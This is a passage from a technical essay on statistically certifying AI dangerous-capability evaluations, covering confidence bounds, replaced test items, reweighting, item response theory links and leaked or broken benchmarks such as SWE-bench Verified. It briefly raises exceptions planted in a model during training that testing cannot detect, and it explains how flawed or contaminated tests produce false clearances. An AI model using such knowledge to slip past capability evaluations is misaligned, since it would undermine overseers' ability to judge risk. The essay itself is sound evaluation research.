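To see why this works, suppose another gambler knows the true rate pₜ in every trial and uses the same ratio a to make a fair bet each time. After n trials, that gambler has aˢ divided by the product of the terms 1 − (1 − a)pₜ. The product of n positive numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power n, so replacing every pₜ with the running average never increases the calculated money. By Ville's inequality, the fair gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the running average stays below the limit at all times with probability at least 95%.

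In the example, the upper limit is 5.6% after the first 100 trials and 14.3% after all 120. The increase is a useful warning, but a longer history can hide it. If the old version had succeeded in ten of 1,000 trials, the limit after the same 20 trials of the new version would be only 3.6%. The running average would not reach 10% until the new version had run 450 trials. Leaving out the old results would prevent this, but the tester would then need as many new trials as for a restarted test.

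## When the test items change

A certificate can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because evaluators replace the test items. They do so when the items become too easy for models, when the answers have leaked into training data, or when the items no longer resemble the threat. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a new benchmark that the testing company built partly because many of the remaining cyber tests rely on publicly known vulnerabilities. The benchmark has models attack real systems with their defences in place.

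### How Google replaced its hard cyber challenges

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such replacement. Google's "key skills" benchmark had 50 challenges, each testing a single step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. That result put Gemini 3 Pro above Google's alert threshold, which is meant to signal that a model may soon reach a critical level.

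Google had expected models to outgrow these challenges and had developed 13 harder ones with an outside partner, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model was still below the critical level. Google also retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little information.

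The old and new results are compatible because they measure different things. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on each of five independent steps will complete all five only about 8% of the time.

A score of 0 out of 13 is limited evidence about complete attacks. Even if the 13 challenges were random draws from a wider class, a model that could solve 20% of that class would solve none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Google's scoring rule, like Anthropic's old one-in-ten rule, requires only one success, but it allows 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with ten attempts and 98% of the time with 200.

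### Items, tasks and capabilities

Whether an old certificate remains valid after items are replaced depends on what it certified. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) distinguish between items, tasks and capabilities in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. *Item* has the same meaning as before. A task is a probability distribution over items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability is a summary of how the model performs across a family of tasks, such as its success rate on each one or its highest success rate on any of them.

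Suppose the task is to exploit known flaws in web applications. An evaluator can replace a leaked flaw with another drawn from the same distribution without changing the task, so a certificate for the task's success rate still holds. Switching from single exploits to complete attacks, as Google did, creates a new task that needs its own certificate.

Many replacements fall between these cases. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite of autonomy tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while an old version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly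 different distribution of difficulty. In Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's terms, METR was now measuring a slightly different capability.

### Reweighting old results

An evaluator may want to know a model's success rate under several distributions of items, such as the old and new versions of a suite. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski call these distributions environments. They ask how many trials are needed so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated success rates in all m environments are within ±ε of the true rates.

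If the m environments are unrelated, any method needs on the order of m/ε² trials. To prove this, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski imagine environments with one item each, where a coin toss sets the model's success rate at either 50% − 2ε or 50% + 2ε. An estimate within ε of the truth reveals which way the coin fell, and this takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. Results from one environment provide no information about the others, so the tester has to run that many trials in each. The same bound applies if the tester only wants to know the highest rate. For a margin of ±5 percentage points, one environment takes about 385 trials, so ten unrelated ones take at least about 3,850.

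Environments that share items can also share trials. Suppose an evaluator has run a model 100 times on each of four kinds of security flaw. The old suite drew equally from all four, but attackers have since moved to the last two:

| Kind of flaw | Successes | Weight, old suite | Weight, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords | 0 of 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Configuration errors | 4 of 100 | 1 | 0 |
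| Web applications | 8 of 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory errors | 20 of 100 | 1 | 2 |

The average success rate on the old suite is 32/400, or 8%. For the new suite, each success on the last two kinds counts twice, which gives 2 × 28/400, or 14%. The estimate rises above a 10% threshold without any new trials.

The weight of an item z is p(z)/q(z), its probability in the environment of interest divided by its probability in the distribution the tester sampled from. The earlier correction for choosing questions adaptively works the same way. The average squared weight measures how much noise the weights add. For the new suite, half the trials have weight 2 and half have weight 0, so the average squared weight is 2. Dividing 400 by 2 shows that the 400 trials are about as informative as 200 trials drawn directly from the new suite.

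A tester who plans ahead can choose q to suit all the environments at once. The quantity V measures how well the best choice does:

V = min over q of max over p of (average of [p(z)/q(z)]² under q) − 1.

V is zero if all the environments are the same and m − 1 if they have no items in common. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that on the order of

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

trials are enough. Their method divides the trials into blocks, calculates the weighted average in each block, and takes the median of these averages, so that a few heavily weighted results cannot distort the estimate. The logarithm appears because all m estimates have to be right at once.

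Suppose there are 20 kinds of flaw and each environment draws equally from ten of them, which makes 184,756 possible environments. If the tester samples all 20 kinds equally, no weight exceeds 2 and V is at most 1. For δ = 5%, the formula then gives about ten times as many trials as for a single environment, instead of 184,756 times as many.

The formula shows how the number of trials grows but is a poor guide to how many are needed in practice. For V = 1 and a margin of ±5 points, the proof needs several blocks of 6,400 trials each. The method also fixes the number of trials in advance. For a verdict on a short list of environments, Hait's weighted confidence sequences are more practical.

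Wu, Sima and Szpankowski also show that a tester who samples from one fixed distribution can't avoid the dependence on V, as long as no weight is extremely large. Whether this holds without that condition is an open question.

Reweighting works poorly when items that were rare in the old suite are common in the new one. If memory errors made up 1% of the old suite and make up half of the new one, each old result on them gets a weight of 50, and 10,000 old trials give about as much precision as 400 new ones. If the old suite had no memory errors, its results can't be reweighted to cover them.

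### Rules and the cases nobody tested

Some claims about a model are rules, such as "it always adds correctly" or "it never writes a working exploit", and a single exception makes them false. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that a tester who can only query the model usually can't certify such a rule.

Suppose a model has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the tester wants to know how many of them lead it to break the rule, to within M. The model might never break it. Or it might break it on a run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. If the tester tries T inputs, the chance of hitting the run is at most

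T × (2M + 1) / 2ⁿ.

As long as this is no more than 1/4, the tester will probably see a clean record in both cases. Any number the tester then reports is wrong by more than M in one of the two cases. Choosing inputs adaptively doesn't help, because the clean results give no information about where the run is. Assuming the model is simple doesn't help much either, since a program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input is in the run.

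For n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and 270,000 tests are too few to distinguish a model that never breaks the rule from one that breaks it on a million inputs. But those million inputs are less than one in a million of the total, and 270,000 random tests with no violations would show at the 5% level that the model breaks the rule on fewer than about 1 in 90,000 inputs. So the theorem rules out certifying that the model never breaks the rule, but still allows certifying that it rarely does. That may be enough for ordinary use, but not if an attacker can find the exceptions or planted them during training.

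The proof covers Boolean circuits, which are simple logical programs. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. They also give an exception, in which the tester knows that the model computes a *parity function* (whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd). Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half the inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the error only about one time in a million. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in language models that would let a tester infer a model's results on new items from its results on old ones.

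### Replacing a fifth of the items

Even without such a structure, part of an old certificate can still hold. Suppose a tester has certified, at an error level of 2.5%, that a model's average success rate over a set of equally weighted items is at most 5%, below the policy's threshold of 10%. Evaluators then replace a fifth of the items.

The retained items contribute at most 5 percentage points to the new average, because they contributed no more than that to the old one. If the model's average rate on the new items is b, then

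new average ≤ 5% + 0.2 × b.

Since b could be 100%, the new average could be as high as 25%, so the old certificate alone is no longer enough. If the tester can show that b is below 25%, the new average is below 10%. Showing this at the 2.5% level takes 13 straight failures, because a model with a 25% success rate would fail 13 times in a row only 2.4% of the time.

The argument holds only if the tester draws an item at random from the new ones for each of the 13 trials and uses the same model and elicitation as in the first test. The two certificates must also share the 5% error level. The tester has to plan the split before the first test, because issuing the first certificate at the full 5% would leave no allowance for error in the second.

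The limit on the retained items holds whichever items the evaluators remove, because a removed item can't have contributed less than zero to the old average. It holds even if the evaluators choose which items to remove after seeing the results.

The more items the evaluators replace, the stricter the test of the new ones has to be:

| Share of items replaced | Limit needed on the new items | Straight failures at the 2.5% level |
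|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 25% | 13 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 28 |
| 50% | 10% | 36 |

Certifying the whole new set from scratch takes 29 straight failures at the 5% level, so the old certificate is worth reusing only if the evaluators replace no more than about 40% of the items. The old certificate itself took 72 straight failures, because it had to show that the rate was below 5% at the 2.5% level. The two tests therefore need 85 trials in total, while two ordinary tests against the 10% threshold would need 58. Reuse makes sense if a strict certificate already exists, but it is a weak reason to obtain one.

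The combined certificate applies only to the average success rate, which can be low even if the rates on a few tasks are high. If a policy sets a separate threshold for each task, the verdicts on the retained tasks remain valid, but each new task needs its own full test.

### Linking old scores to new ones

People who design exams have long had to compare scores on different sets of questions. Their usual tool is *item response theory*, which models the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

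1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Fitting this model separately to two sets of items puts the abilities on two scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Test designers convert between them using *anchors*, which are items that appear in both sets.

The Duolingo English Test, whose bank of questions changes continually, is a large-scale example. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, fit the model separately to each quarter's results, drop the anchors that fit worst, and choose the conversion that best aligns the remaining anchors' curves. They repeat the conversion for many plausible values of the item parameters, so that the final estimates reflect uncertainty about the link. Individual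 anchors can change in difficulty as long as the group as a whole does not. Over four quarters, the item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

Each of those quarters had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, but AI evaluators may have run only a few models on both sets. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks typically have far more items and fewer test-takers than the exams for which the standard methods were developed, and that models' abilities may be clustered.

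AI evaluators have the advantage that they can run the same model on every item. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as anchors in this way. But METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some older models were no longer available or would have needed major changes to their tools.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven models with time horizons from both of METR's suites. If every time horizon on the new suite were the same multiple of the old one, the slope between them on a logarithmic scale would be 1. Costa estimated a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a model with twice another's time horizon on the old suite has about 2.3 times its time horizon on the new one, so no single conversion factor works. The link is also imprecise, and Costa estimates that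 evaluators would need roughly 23 to 31 shared models to reliably detect a slope 10% away from 1.

A link is harder to estimate when models succeed on nearly every item, because few items still distinguish between them. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even its enlarged suite nearly saturated. The next month, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones.

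An item response model can therefore predict a success rate on new items, but a clearance based on that prediction alone is only as reliable as the link. It is safer to base the verdict on trials of the new items and use the prediction to decide how to bet, as with earlier models' results on a question bank.

### When the anchors have leaked

Good anchors are items that evaluators have used for a long time, so they have had more chances to leak. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, shows how serious leaks can be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete such work as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its safety framework at the time.

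In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for six percentage points of the score. In at least one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software.

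Leaked items mostly cause false alarms. If a model has memorised the answers to a tenth of the items and can't do any of the others, its success rate is 10%, and a valid test will not clear it if the threshold is just below 10%. Failures on leaked items still count towards a clearance, since a model that fails after seeing the answer would presumably fail without it.

Leaked anchors also distort the link between two sets. Suppose all the old items are equally hard, and a model would succeed on 50% of them if none had leaked. But it has memorised a fifth of them, so it scores 60%. On a harder new set with no leaks, it scores 27%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the leak will overestimate how much harder the new items are. The evaluator will then convert an old threshold of 50% to about 20% on the new set instead of 27%, and models that score between 20% and 27% will raise false alarms.

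The opposite error is possible if evaluators use a contaminated score to decide what is harmless. If a model scores 60% with the help of leaked items and has caused no trouble, they might set the alarm threshold at 60%. A model that succeeds on 58% of the items without that help would then pass, even though it is more capable than the first model.

Dropping the anchors that fit worst helps when only a few have leaked. If most have leaked, the clean ones fit worst, and the procedure may drop them instead. Private anchors reduce this risk, as does testing models that finished training before the items became public. If one of these older models scores 30% on both the old and new sets, the sets are probably about equally hard for models of its kind. In that case, a newer model that scores 60% on the old set and 45% on the new one has probably seen some of the old answers.

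Replacing leaked items can introduce new scoring errors. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Broken tasks can cause false clearances. If the tests for 30% of tasks reject every correct solution, a model that really succeeds 60% of the time will score 42%, below a 50% threshold.
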